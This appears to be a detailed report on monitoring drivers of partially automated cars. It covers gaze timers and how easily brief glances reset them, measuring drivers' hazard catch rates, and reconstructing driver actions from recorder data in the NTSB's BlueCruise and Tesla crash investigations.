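The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB cites the more stringent tests of IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European new-car rating program, as part of its case for one.

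UN Regulation 171 originally covered only systems that require hands on the wheel. According to MLIT's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について（UN-R171 関係）* (2025), a briefing from Japan's transport ministry, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a first revision in March 2025 that allows hands-off lane keeping on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records a second revision in June 2026. The summary of that revision in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) mentions better monitoring of disengaged drivers, but also maneuvers that the car initiates while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but had reservations about the car-initiated maneuvers, because they may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

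When a car no longer requires hands on the wheel, the main check on the driver is the time since they last looked at the road. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects to relying on this measure. It argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and that current eye tracking cannot detect this.

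### How a brief glance can defeat the timer

The time limit on a gaze clock matters less if the clock is very easy to reset. According to the NTSB, a glance as short as a single 0.2-second observation can restart BlueCruise's five-second timer. That is one reading in the monitoring system's stored data, which has five readings a second.

Suppose a driver looks down at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glances up for 0.2 seconds, and repeats this for a minute. The driver spends 96 percent of the minute looking away, and at 70 mph the car travels almost 500 feet during each look down. The timer never reaches five seconds, so no alert sounds. The average elapsed time is only 2.3 seconds, which would look like excellent supervision. Similarly, in the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds of the last five, and the system rated him as attentive.

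A fifth of a second may be enough to notice that a car is there, but probably not to judge whether it is moving. The original UN text nevertheless sets 200 milliseconds as the minimum for a look back to count, though it also requires the look to last long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must also deal with repeated short looks away, for example by requiring a longer look back or issuing an alert immediately. The text does not specify how many short looks away are too many, so two approved cars may respond differently to the same driver.

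The simpler solution is to require a longer look at the road. If the timer reset only after two continuous seconds of looking forward, the driver in the example would get an alert about five seconds after first looking down.

The other solution is to add up the time spent looking away:

accumulated time = total seconds of looking away during the last W seconds

Suppose the car issues an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds in a 30-second window. The driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would get an alert after 10.4 seconds. Someone who checks the speedometer for half a second every five seconds would accumulate only three seconds and get no alert.

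A car needs the simple timer as well as the accumulated total, because the total alone would let a driver look away for almost ten seconds without a break. The total also falls slowly. After the alert at 10.4 seconds, it would stay at 10 seconds for nearly 20 seconds more even if the driver watched the road throughout, because the earlier looks away would still be inside the window. The system should therefore issue the alert only while the driver is looking away, or it will alert drivers who are already watching the road again. A longer window catches slower patterns of distraction, but it also keeps the total high for longer.

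The NTSB has recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers about short distractions that accumulate over a long period. The UN rules may change in a similar way. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a draft from May 2026 would add an assessment of how the driver's gaze changes direction and set a three-second limit for looking at the dashboard.

Neither kind of timer helps if the system counts looking at something else as looking at the road. BlueCruise treats any gaze toward the windshield as attentive, so both the simple timer and the accumulated total stay at zero while a driver looks at a phone held up in front of the windshield. The NTSB has asked Ford to equip its new cars to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held there.

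## Telling better automation from a less watchful driver

An intervention rate can fall because the automation makes fewer mistakes or because the driver catches fewer of them. The intervention log can look the same in both cases, so a lower rate could mean that the car has become safer or more dangerous.

### Hazards and the catch rate

A simple model shows why. Let a hazard be a situation that the automation mishandles, so that a collision or other dangerous event is likely unless the driver acts. Let the catch rate be the share of hazards in which the driver acts in time. Then

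safety-relevant interventions = hazards × catch rate

missed hazards = hazards × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an old version of the software produces 10 hazards per 1,000 miles and its drivers catch 90 percent of them. That gives 9 safety-relevant interventions and 1 missed hazard. A new version produces 5 hazards over the same distance, but its drivers trust it more and catch 70 percent, which gives 3.5 interventions and 1.5 missed hazards. Interventions have fallen by 61 percent even though missed hazards have risen by half.

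A developer cannot infer the hazards from the interventions alone. The table gives three explanations for the same fall from 9 to 3.5 interventions per 1,000 miles.

| | Hazards | Catch rate | Interventions | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| New version, drivers as watchful as before | 3.9 | 90% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| New version, drivers less watchful | 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
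| New version no better, drivers much less watchful | 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 |

A large enough improvement in the software can offset some loss of driver vigilance. If the old version produced 10 hazards per 1,000 miles and drivers missed one, a new version that produces 5 leads to fewer misses as long as drivers catch more than 80 percent. If the new version produces less than one hazard per 1,000 miles, drivers will miss fewer than before even if they never intervene. The risk is greatest when the automation is good enough for drivers to relax but still produces hazards that they need to catch.

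A missed hazard doesn't always cause a crash, because another driver may swerve or the stopped car ahead may move off. If one missed hazard in a thousand led to a crash, the old version would have one crash per million miles and the new version would have 1.5. Few developers drive enough test miles to detect that difference from crash counts.

Real logs also contain interventions that no hazard required, and these can become less frequent for unrelated reasons. For example, a nervous new owner may brake at every merge for a week and then stop. Other interventions are accidental. An Autopilot user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to avoid switching the system off by mistake when turning the wheel to prove that someone was holding it. The model therefore applies only to interventions that reviewers have identified as safety-relevant.

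The catch rate also depends on how much time the hazard leaves the driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how quickly drivers take over after a takeover request. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are usually right-skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the average.

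Because of that skew, a modest slowdown can cause many more late responses. In an invented example, a hazard leaves drivers 4 seconds to respond. Their response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 seconds and a shape parameter of 0.6, so the average is 2.4 seconds and 12 percent of drivers respond too late. If every response takes 50 percent longer, the average rises to 3.6 seconds, which is still under 4, but 32 percent of drivers respond too late. The times that Liang and colleagues reviewed come from Level 3 systems, and a Level 2 driver who gets no warning probably takes longer.

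### Drivers who watched and did not act

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to stage a hazard and count the drivers who respond in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments that did this with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag straight ahead, and the automation did not respond.

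Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object, so the catch rate was 72 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 61 to 81 percent. The car's reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so all 21 would have had near-perfect scores on a gaze timer. The researchers had also told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, but that did not prevent the crashes either.

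In *The automation effect* (2020), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Pipkorn examined the same 76 drivers in more detail. To simulate automation, a hidden test driver controlled the car from the back seat with a second steering wheel and pedals, a common method for studying a more reliable system than anyone can yet build. Some participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and others did not. Pipkorn used video to time when each participant first looked surprised, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked.

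Drivers who had to hold the wheel began steering no earlier than the others and crashed just as often. All but one of the 76 drivers showed surprise, so nearly all had probably noticed something was wrong. Some who crashed steered too late, while others never reached for the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. In interviews afterwards, drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, while those who had avoided the object said they had been unsure or had not expected the car to deal with it.

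The result is strong evidence that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel do not guarantee a response, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary owners would fail to respond. All the participants in Pipkorn's thesis worked for Volvo Cars, although none developed automated driving, and half an hour of flawless driving on a test track may build trust faster than a commute does. Pipkorn included a manual-driving comparison only in a second experiment, so it is unclear how many of the 76 would have hit the object when driving manually.

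The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared how drivers responded to staged hazards with the automation on and when driving manually. With the automation on, they made their first relevant maneuver significantly later, and their time to collision (TTC) was lower. Most of the manual drivers acted before the danger had fully developed.

Holding the wheel may still help with other hazards. Pipkorn contrasts her result with a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, in which the car began to drift out of its lane without warning. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel helped in that experiment, but the car required it only of drivers who had ignored reminders to look at the road. The results may differ because drivers holding the wheel can feel the car steering wrongly, but feel nothing unusual when it drives straight toward a garbage bag.

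In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) gave 96 people a modified Infiniti with more or less capable steering assistance and trained them to expect more or less of it, regardless of its actual capability. Each participant drove on public roads and then on a test track, sometimes while texting or watching a video. Midway through the track session, the car either left its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden until then.

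Drivers trained to expect more of the car took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, whichever car they had. But neither the training nor the car's real capability measurably affected how quickly they responded to the surprise. Several drivers never braked for the slow vehicle and let the cruise control slow the car, so a log would have recorded no intervention. Whether that was a lapse or a correct judgment depends on what the cruise control could handle.

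A warning can make a large difference, so a catch rate measured with a warning can't be applied to hazards that come without one. In Pipkorn's second experiment, 17 drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and a takeover request came five to six seconds before roadworks became visible. All of them took over and steered through the cones without hitting any, about as well as when they drove manually throughout. They had also met the same roadworks before, which made the task easier.

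### Prompt answers to alerts

Drivers can look at a hazard and still fail to act, and a steering nudge in response to an alert is even weaker evidence that they are ready to act. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The researchers labeled video of each alert, and of the ten seconds before and after it, frame by frame.

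According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary of this and a related study, the 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, initial alerts per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent, while alerts that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car and what would stop its alerts. They usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds.

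On video, the same drivers spent more of the time around the alerts looking away, with both hands off the wheel, or doing something other than driving, even though each alert was shorter. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert ended. Counting every nudge as an interaction would have made these drivers appear to supervise more closely in the fourth week than in the first.

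Mueller and colleagues labeled only the video around alerts, so the drivers' attention at other times may have changed differently. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases in which the car locked a driver out of Autopilot. The cars also ran a dozen versions of Tesla's software during the study, and updates could account for part of the change in alerts. About half the alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough, so an alert did not prove that the driver was inattentive. The study also did not measure how drivers responded to hazards.

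The related study followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than with it off, although the car required them to keep their hands on the wheel. One group, recruited because they drove a lot on highways, did such things for over 30 percent of the time the automation was on. IIHS's earlier *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's system as at the start.

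These findings conflict with the four-week study of 120 drivers by Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), who found about as much secondary activity with the automation on as off. This may be because their cars needed frequent intervention. Four weeks with one car may also be too short for stable habits to form, especially as drivers in some of the Volvo groups were still changing their behavior in the second half of the month.

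Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*, observed drivers for much longer. Over 14 months, 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles with a pre-production Level 2 system switched on. That is an average of about 13,000 miles each, compared with fewer than 900 for each of the Tesla drivers. The 27 drivers responded quickly to reminders and takeover alerts, complied at a high rate and showed no sign of learning to ignore the alerts over time.

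This is good evidence that people can keep answering alerts for more than a year, and it is consistent with the Tesla study, in which drivers also answered faster with practice. The two studies interpret quick responses differently. Llaneras and colleagues conclude that their system promotes proper use, while IIHS warns that a change in how drivers respond does not necessarily mean that they pay more attention. Counting prompt responses cannot show which interpretation is right, because a driver who responds well to every alert may still miss a hazard that doesn't trigger one.

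### Disengagements and the hazards they leave out

Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology viewed drivers more favorably in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They searched video of 18,928 Autopilot disengagements for "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. Annotators agreed on 8,729 such situations. The researchers concluded that these drivers had maintained "functional vigilance". According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the term covers detecting critical signals and choosing sensibly when to drive and when to supervise.

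*MIT Study*, a summary by the reader Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 percent of cases and reacted rapidly in 4.5 percent, and 4.9 percent fell into neither group. No driver responded slowly or missed a situation. The data came from 323,384 miles of driving, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot.

Because the sample began with disengagements, the 18,928 events could not include any in which a driver failed to notice a hazard and Autopilot stayed on. In the model above, this method would find the 3.5 hazards that drivers of the new version caught but none of the 1.5 they missed, so the catch rate would appear to be 100 percent instead of 70.

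The study still provides some evidence of vigilance. A driver who reacted too late would often have switched the system off when reacting, and the annotators would have seen a slow response. They found none, which suggests that when these drivers did act, they acted in time. But in the many cases where the driver took over early, nobody knows whether Autopilot would have handled the situation, so not all of these situations are hazards in the model's sense.

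Drivers may be good at foreseeing some problems and poor at noticing others. A person who switches Autopilot off before every complicated junction but reads messages while driving on the empty road beyond it would do well in the MIT study and badly in the Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues. This driver's catch rate would be high for hazards that can be predicted from the road layout and low for a stopped car after a bend.

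### Takeovers and the feeling of control

Researchers could try to judge supervision from drivers' own accounts instead of a count of interventions. George and colleagues compared the two in their simulator experiment with 24 drivers. After each of eight drives with automation, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had enough control, whether they felt responsible for the driving and whether the car had understood their intentions. They expected drivers who took over more often to feel more responsible and less understood by the car.

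George and colleagues found no link between the number of takeovers and any of the seven ratings. Contrary to their expectations, participants who reacted later to the automation's failures tended to report more control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. If that is right, a driver's sense of control is also a poor measure of vigilance.

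The takeover counts also depended on how the steering worked. In one design, the driver took over completely by twisting the wheel hard enough, and each instance counted as a takeover. In the other, the driver and the automation steered together, and a takeover was counted whenever they began to push against each other. With shared steering, drivers had far more takeovers (by about 1.4 standard deviations) and reacted sooner to failures. The extra takeovers do not prove that these drivers were more vigilant, because the rule for counting them was different.

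With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a weak link between takeovers and ratings. The automation also failed in all eight drives, and the researchers had warned participants that it might. Drivers who expect a failure have more reason to watch than ordinary drivers do, so the experiment does not show how takeovers and vigilance are related when failures are rare.

### The test driver in Tempe

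Test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, but they can lose attention in the same way. On March 18, 2018, a prototype that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with one test driver on board. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted where she was going. The test driver had been watching a program on a phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

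Under the model, this was a missed hazard. But the test driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which switched the automation off. A simple count of driver-initiated disengagements would include this one alongside those that prevented a collision. Counting only interventions early enough to change the outcome would avoid this error.

A driver's inattention also improves the software's intervention record, as long as nothing goes wrong. A test driver who looks at a phone for half of every shift will intervene less often than one who watches throughout, so a developer who rewards long distances between interventions may be rewarding inattention.

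The NTSB criticized Uber's supervision of its test drivers. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars, although they could have. In *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles*, Cosmin-Spanoche (2024) argues that this gap in oversight is general, because most measures for such vehicles rate the automation and neglect how it works with its safety driver. Her thesis on automated trucks proposes adding measures of alerts, changes of control and trust.

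### Finding out which one changed

The easiest check is to hold the software constant. If drivers make 9 safety-relevant interventions per 1,000 miles in their first week and 6 in their fourth, with the same version on the same routes, the drop is probably due to a change in the drivers, since the number of hazards has probably not changed much. To compare two versions, a developer can assign drivers to them at random and, where possible, not tell them which one they have. This keeps experienced, relaxed drivers from being concentrated in the group with the newer software. Drivers may still relax because the new version is better, so the developer also has to measure directly how often they catch hazards.

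Staged hazards measure the catch rate directly, but they require many drivers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 70 percent, a researcher needs about 62 drivers in each group. Each driver can be truly surprised only once. In an experiment by Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more after the staged event than before it, so a second event would have tested more careful drivers.

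Dividing the rate of safety-relevant interventions on the road by the catch rate on the track gives an estimate of how often hazards occur. For the new version above, that is 3.5 ÷ 0.7 = 5 hazards per 1,000 miles. The estimate is accurate only if drivers catch real hazards about as often as they catch the staged one. Drivers who miss a garbage bag that appears suddenly may still catch nearly every slow drift toward the lane line.

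**Gaze data** cover ordinary driving, with no need to stage anything. They are most useful in combination with a staged test:

catch rate = share of hazards at which the driver is looking × chance of acting when looking

If drivers are looking at the road when 90 percent of hazards begin, and 72 percent of those looking act in time, as in the experiment by Victor and colleagues, drivers catch about 65 percent of hazards. An estimate based on gaze alone would be 90 percent. The 65 percent figure assumes that drivers who are looking away never look up in time, so the real figure may be somewhat higher.

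Tracking where drivers look can also help distinguish better software from less watchful drivers. If interventions fall by 61 percent and drivers look at the road as much as before, better software becomes a more plausible explanation, although drivers could still be looking without expecting to act. If interventions fall but drivers look away twice as much, the developer should not attribute the whole fall to the software.

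**Independent video review** can find the hazards that nobody acted on. For instance, the car may run a stop sign at an empty junction while the driver looks at the scenery. Nothing happens, and the intervention log contains no trace of it. Reviewers can find such events only if they watch stretches of driving that someone has chosen without regard to interventions or alerts. Once they have counted the missed hazards,

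catch rate = caught hazards ÷ (caught hazards + missed hazards)

With 35 hazards caught and 15 missed in 10,000 miles, the catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 81 percent. At 60 mph, 10,000 miles produces 167 hours of video. Reviewing a random tenth of it would save most of the work but would find only one or two of the missed hazards.

Software can narrow the search by flagging moments when the driver did nothing even though the TTC was very short, the car crossed a lane line or the automation braked hard. But it finds only the kinds of hazard that someone thought to flag, so it would miss the stop sign. Checking a random sample of unflagged driving shows how much the flags leave out. Counterfactual replay can test whether the automation would have mishandled the situations in which the driver did act.

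Reviewers' labels also need checking. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, a senior annotator checked a random 30 percent of the labeled video segments, and the head of the annotation team checked another 10 percent.

### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Drivers and reviewers both overlook some hazards. If some hazards appear on both the drivers' list and the reviewers' list, analysts can use that overlap to estimate how many hazards both overlooked. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area from two incomplete counts.

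Suppose the driver caught 9 hazards on a set of trips, and reviewers watching the video found 8, including 6 of the driver's 9.

| | Reviewers found it | Reviewers did not find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver acted | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Driver did not act | 2 | 1 (estimated) | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The reviewers found 6 of the driver's 9 hazards, or two-thirds. If they found two-thirds of all hazards, their 8 imply a total of 12:

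estimated hazards = driver's count × reviewers' count ÷ shared count = 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12

The two lists contain 11 different hazards, one fewer than the estimated total of 12, which suggests that the driver and the reviewers both missed the same one. The driver therefore caught an estimated 9 ÷ 12 = 75 percent of the hazards. Without the reviewers' list, nothing would have shown that the driver had missed any. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and a standard formula for small samples puts the total at about 11 to 14.

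That range allows for chance but not for a failure of the main assumption, which is that the two sources are independent. This means the reviewers must be equally likely to list a hazard whether the driver caught it or missed it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

Some hazards are easier for everyone to see, which makes the formula overstate the catch rate. Suppose there were 20 hazards, 10 obvious and 10 subtle, and that the driver and the reviewers each noticed 80 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. On average, each would find 9 hazards, and 6.5 of those would be the same. The formula would then give 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12.5 hazards, and a catch rate of 72 percent, when the true rate would be 45 percent.

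The driver's reaction can also alert the reviewers. If the car brakes hard in the video, they will look for a reason, so they will find a larger share of the hazards the driver caught than of those the driver missed. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Reviewers can reduce this bias by using only the road-facing camera and stopping the video at the driver's first input.

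Early action by the driver has the opposite effect. A driver who slows well before a difficult merge may leave reviewers with nothing to notice. If the reviewers had found only 4 of the driver's 9 hazards, plus the same 2 that the driver missed, the estimated total would have been 9 × 6 ÷ 4 = 13.5 hazards. The driver would have looked less vigilant because acting early left fewer hazards for the reviewers to find.

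Estimating obvious and subtle hazards separately would in principle remove the error in the 20-hazard example. But the driver and the reviewers would both list the same subtle hazard only once in every ten such sets of trips, and the formula can't be used when their lists have no hazards in common. Automatic flags can serve as a third source, particularly if they pick up events that people tend to overlook. If many flagged hazards are on neither the driver's list nor the reviewers', the estimate of 12 is too low.

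## Reconstructing the driver's last actions before a crash

After a crash, investigators use stored data to work out when the driver last acted. Most recorders in cars keep only a few seconds of data, so investigators can often establish only a minimum time since that action, such as "at least 5 seconds". The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of early 2024 are good examples because the NTSB published what each recorder had stored and what it had missed.

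### The procedure

A reconstruction has four steps:

1. Collect the data from every recorder in the car, from the other vehicles and from the manufacturer's servers.
2. Convert all times to seconds before impact.
3. Find the latest input of each kind, keeping pedals, steering, buttons and gaze separate.
4. If a record contains no input of a certain kind, give the length of that record as a lower bound.

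An older record sometimes also gives an upper bound. If the last 5 seconds contain no braking, and an earlier record shows the driver braking 90 seconds before impact, the time since the driver last braked is between 5 and 90 seconds.

Investigators look first at the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. US law does not require one, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 percent of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles can record such data. In the two Fords, the recorder was part of the airbag control module, and the police read it themselves. The NTSB needed Ford's technicians and a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system to get the data on BlueCruise and the driver's gaze. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

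A recorder may also contain data from a different event. The Toyota Prius in the Philadelphia crash had three events in its memory, none from that night. Its ignition was probably off when it was struck, and it could not record a crash in that state.

Clock times are a poor way to align records from different sources. The police report listed the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., but the Ford's data listed it at 3:16. The impact is a better reference because it triggers the car's recorders. However, the data that the car sends to the manufacturer while driving is timestamped only by time of day, to the whole second. The NTSB matched this data to the crash time stored in the driver monitoring module, so an event "8 seconds before impact" could be off by a second or so.

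Distance can be used to check the alignment. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors placed the stationary car 49 feet ahead in the reading labeled 0.4 seconds before impact. At 71 mph, the Ford would cover 42 feet in that time. It would cover the remaining distance of about 7 feet in 0.07 seconds, which is less than the 0.2 seconds between readings.

### What San Antonio's recorders kept

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford had five possible sources of data.

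| Source | Period covered, before impact | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Last 5 s | No braking, accelerating or evasive steering |
| Driver monitoring module | Last 5 s | Gaze direction five times a second, no pedal use, one photograph of the driver |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing saved | |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | About 10 min, ending 5 min 30 s before | Speed, driving mode and hands-on-wheel alerts, once a second |
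| Gaze events sent to Ford | From about 25 min to 6 s before | Alerts, and whether the driver was looking at the road |

The BlueCruise module should have stored what the sensors detected, whether a collision warning sounded, and pictures of the road. Ford suggested that the car had lost the electrical power needed to save the data. But police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had some power. The NTSB could not determine why the module had failed.

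The driver last used a pedal at least 5 seconds before impact, but the records can't show whether it was 6 seconds or 10 minutes.

The time of the driver's last steering input is harder to determine. The modules recorded only small changes in the steering angle, which the NTSB attributes to the system keeping the car in its lane. That rules out a swerve in the last 5 seconds, but perhaps not a light touch on the wheel. During the 10 minutes of continuous data, the driver twice twisted the wheel after an alert, so he last did so no more than about 15 and a half minutes before impact. The evidence therefore supports only a range from a few seconds to a quarter of an hour, which is of little practical use.

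The gaze record shows that in the last 5 seconds the driver looked at the center screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He had been following directions to a charging station. His three glances at the road add up to 1.0 second. One passage of the NTSB report gives this total as at most 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single glance at the road.

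### Two clocks, one instant

From these records we can calculate the time since the driver last used a pedal and the time since he last looked at the road, for the same instants.

| Before impact | Since last pedal use | Since last look at the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s | At least 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s |
| 3.2 s | At least 1.8 s | 0 s |
| 1.6 s | At least 3.4 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.2 s | At least 4.8 s | 1.0 s |
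| 0 s | At least 5.0 s | 0 s |

At impact, the driver had not used the pedals for at least 5 seconds, and the time since his last glance at the road was zero because he had just looked at it. Both figures are correct, but a report that gave only the second would suggest that he was supervising the car. The car's software also rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because even a glance of 0.2 seconds restarted its timer.

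The first row has a lower bound in both columns because the driver was already looking at the screen when the record began. The photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, would have been misleading by itself because it shows him upright and facing forward, while the gaze data indicates that he was looking at the screen.

The gaze events extend the history further back. The car sounded alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At each alert, the gaze clock was at either 5 or 8 seconds, but the data does not show which.

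The NTSB adds these two periods to the 4 seconds in the final record and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The sum is right, but the 30-second period is slightly too short. The alert 29 seconds before impact means that the driver had been looking away since 34 or 37 seconds before impact, so most of that time falls outside the last 30 seconds. The data confirm 10 to 13 seconds of looking away within those 30 seconds. Both totals are minimums, because they omit shorter periods of looking away and the time the driver took to respond to each alert.

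The Honda had been in view for longer than the period the in-vehicle modules recorded. The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was roughly 880 feet ahead. The driver must have looked up briefly soon afterwards, because the alert ends only when the driver looks at the road.

To stop in time, the driver would have had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before the recorded impact, assuming emergency braking at 1 g, which is about the most that a car like this can achieve on dry asphalt. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked at an in-car display for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. With that response time, the driver would have had to recognize the danger nearly 4 seconds before impact, when he was looking at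 the screen.

The driver's own account would have been a poor substitute for the data. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not remember any alerts.

### What two more seconds showed in Philadelphia

On March 3, 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius ahead. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. This time the BlueCruise module worked, but it was designed to keep only the last 2 seconds of data before impact.

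In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors registered a moving vehicle at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, then nothing until 0.4 seconds, when they registered the stationary Elantra. The system's confidence in that detection was 0, on a scale where automatic braking needs 5. It requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, so the driver had no useful warning. The San Antonio record lacks this sensor data, so it is unknown whether the sensors detected the Honda.

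The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The NTSB wanted to know whether the Genesis had blocked the Ford driver's view of them. On an empty road with the same curve, she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at her speed. But the module's record begins after the Genesis had left the lane, so the investigators could not determine how much of that time she had.

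Combining the recorders gives the following times at the moment of impact.

| Driver action | Time since the last one | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | At least 5 s | Airbag control module |
| Braking | At least 5 s, probably at least 86 s | Driving mode |
| Twisting the wheel | At most about 103 s | BlueCruise activation |
| Looking at the road, as the car rated it | 0 s | Driver monitoring module |
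| Looking at the road, if she was watching a phone throughout | At least 5 s | Photograph of the driver |

The figures for braking and twisting the wheel are inferences. BlueCruise entered hands-free mode 86 seconds before impact, and the data sent to Ford shows no later change of mode. Braking switches BlueCruise off, so the driver probably did not brake after that, assuming the log contains every change. The driver had switched BlueCruise on 103 seconds before impact, which is possible only while twisting the wheel slightly. Pressing the accelerator doesn't switch BlueCruise off, so the mode record can't be used to extend the figure for accelerating.

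The last two rows differ because the gaze record is doubtful. It shows the driver looking at the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds, but the photograph shows a dark rectangular object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another person in the same position in a similar Mach-E and had him look at a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways.

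The driver's phone records showed a five-second call 9 minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time, but such records do not show app use. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using the phone. It also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the state's legal standard, so she might have failed to respond even if she was looking at the road.

### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

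The NTSB's earlier investigations into fatal crashes involving partial automation relied on steering torque records because the Teslas involved had no camera monitoring the driver.

In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla drove under a truck that was crossing the highway. The car had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use. His last recorded action was to raise the set speed, less than two minutes before impact. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, another Tesla hit a highway barrier. It had detected the driver's hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds before impact, but not in the last 6. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the driver switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before hitting a truck, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last 8.

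A torque sensor can miss a light grip, so these records do not prove that the drivers had let go. They do show that the time since the last interaction can vary widely between fatal crashes. A clock counting from the last button press would have read nearly two minutes in Williston but only about 10 seconds in Delray Beach. In Mountain View, the driver's hands had been on the wheel for more than half of the last minute, but the NTSB found that he had been playing a game on his phone.

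NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, EA22-002, which closed in April 2024, covers a larger set of cases. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least 5 seconds before impact. NHTSA found that drivers in many of the crashes it examined had braked or steered late or not at all. This is strong evidence that inattentive supervision contributes to crashes. It cannot be used to estimate how often drivers respond late, because NHTSA concentrated on frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to act, and most drivers who did act in time avoided a crash and so were not included.

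### Why crashes need comparison driving

None of these cases shows how the risk of a crash changes as the time since the driver's last interaction grows. Suppose the driver had not touched a pedal for over a minute in 60 percent of crashes. If the same is true of 60 percent of ordinary automated driving, the crashes are no evidence that a long gap adds risk.

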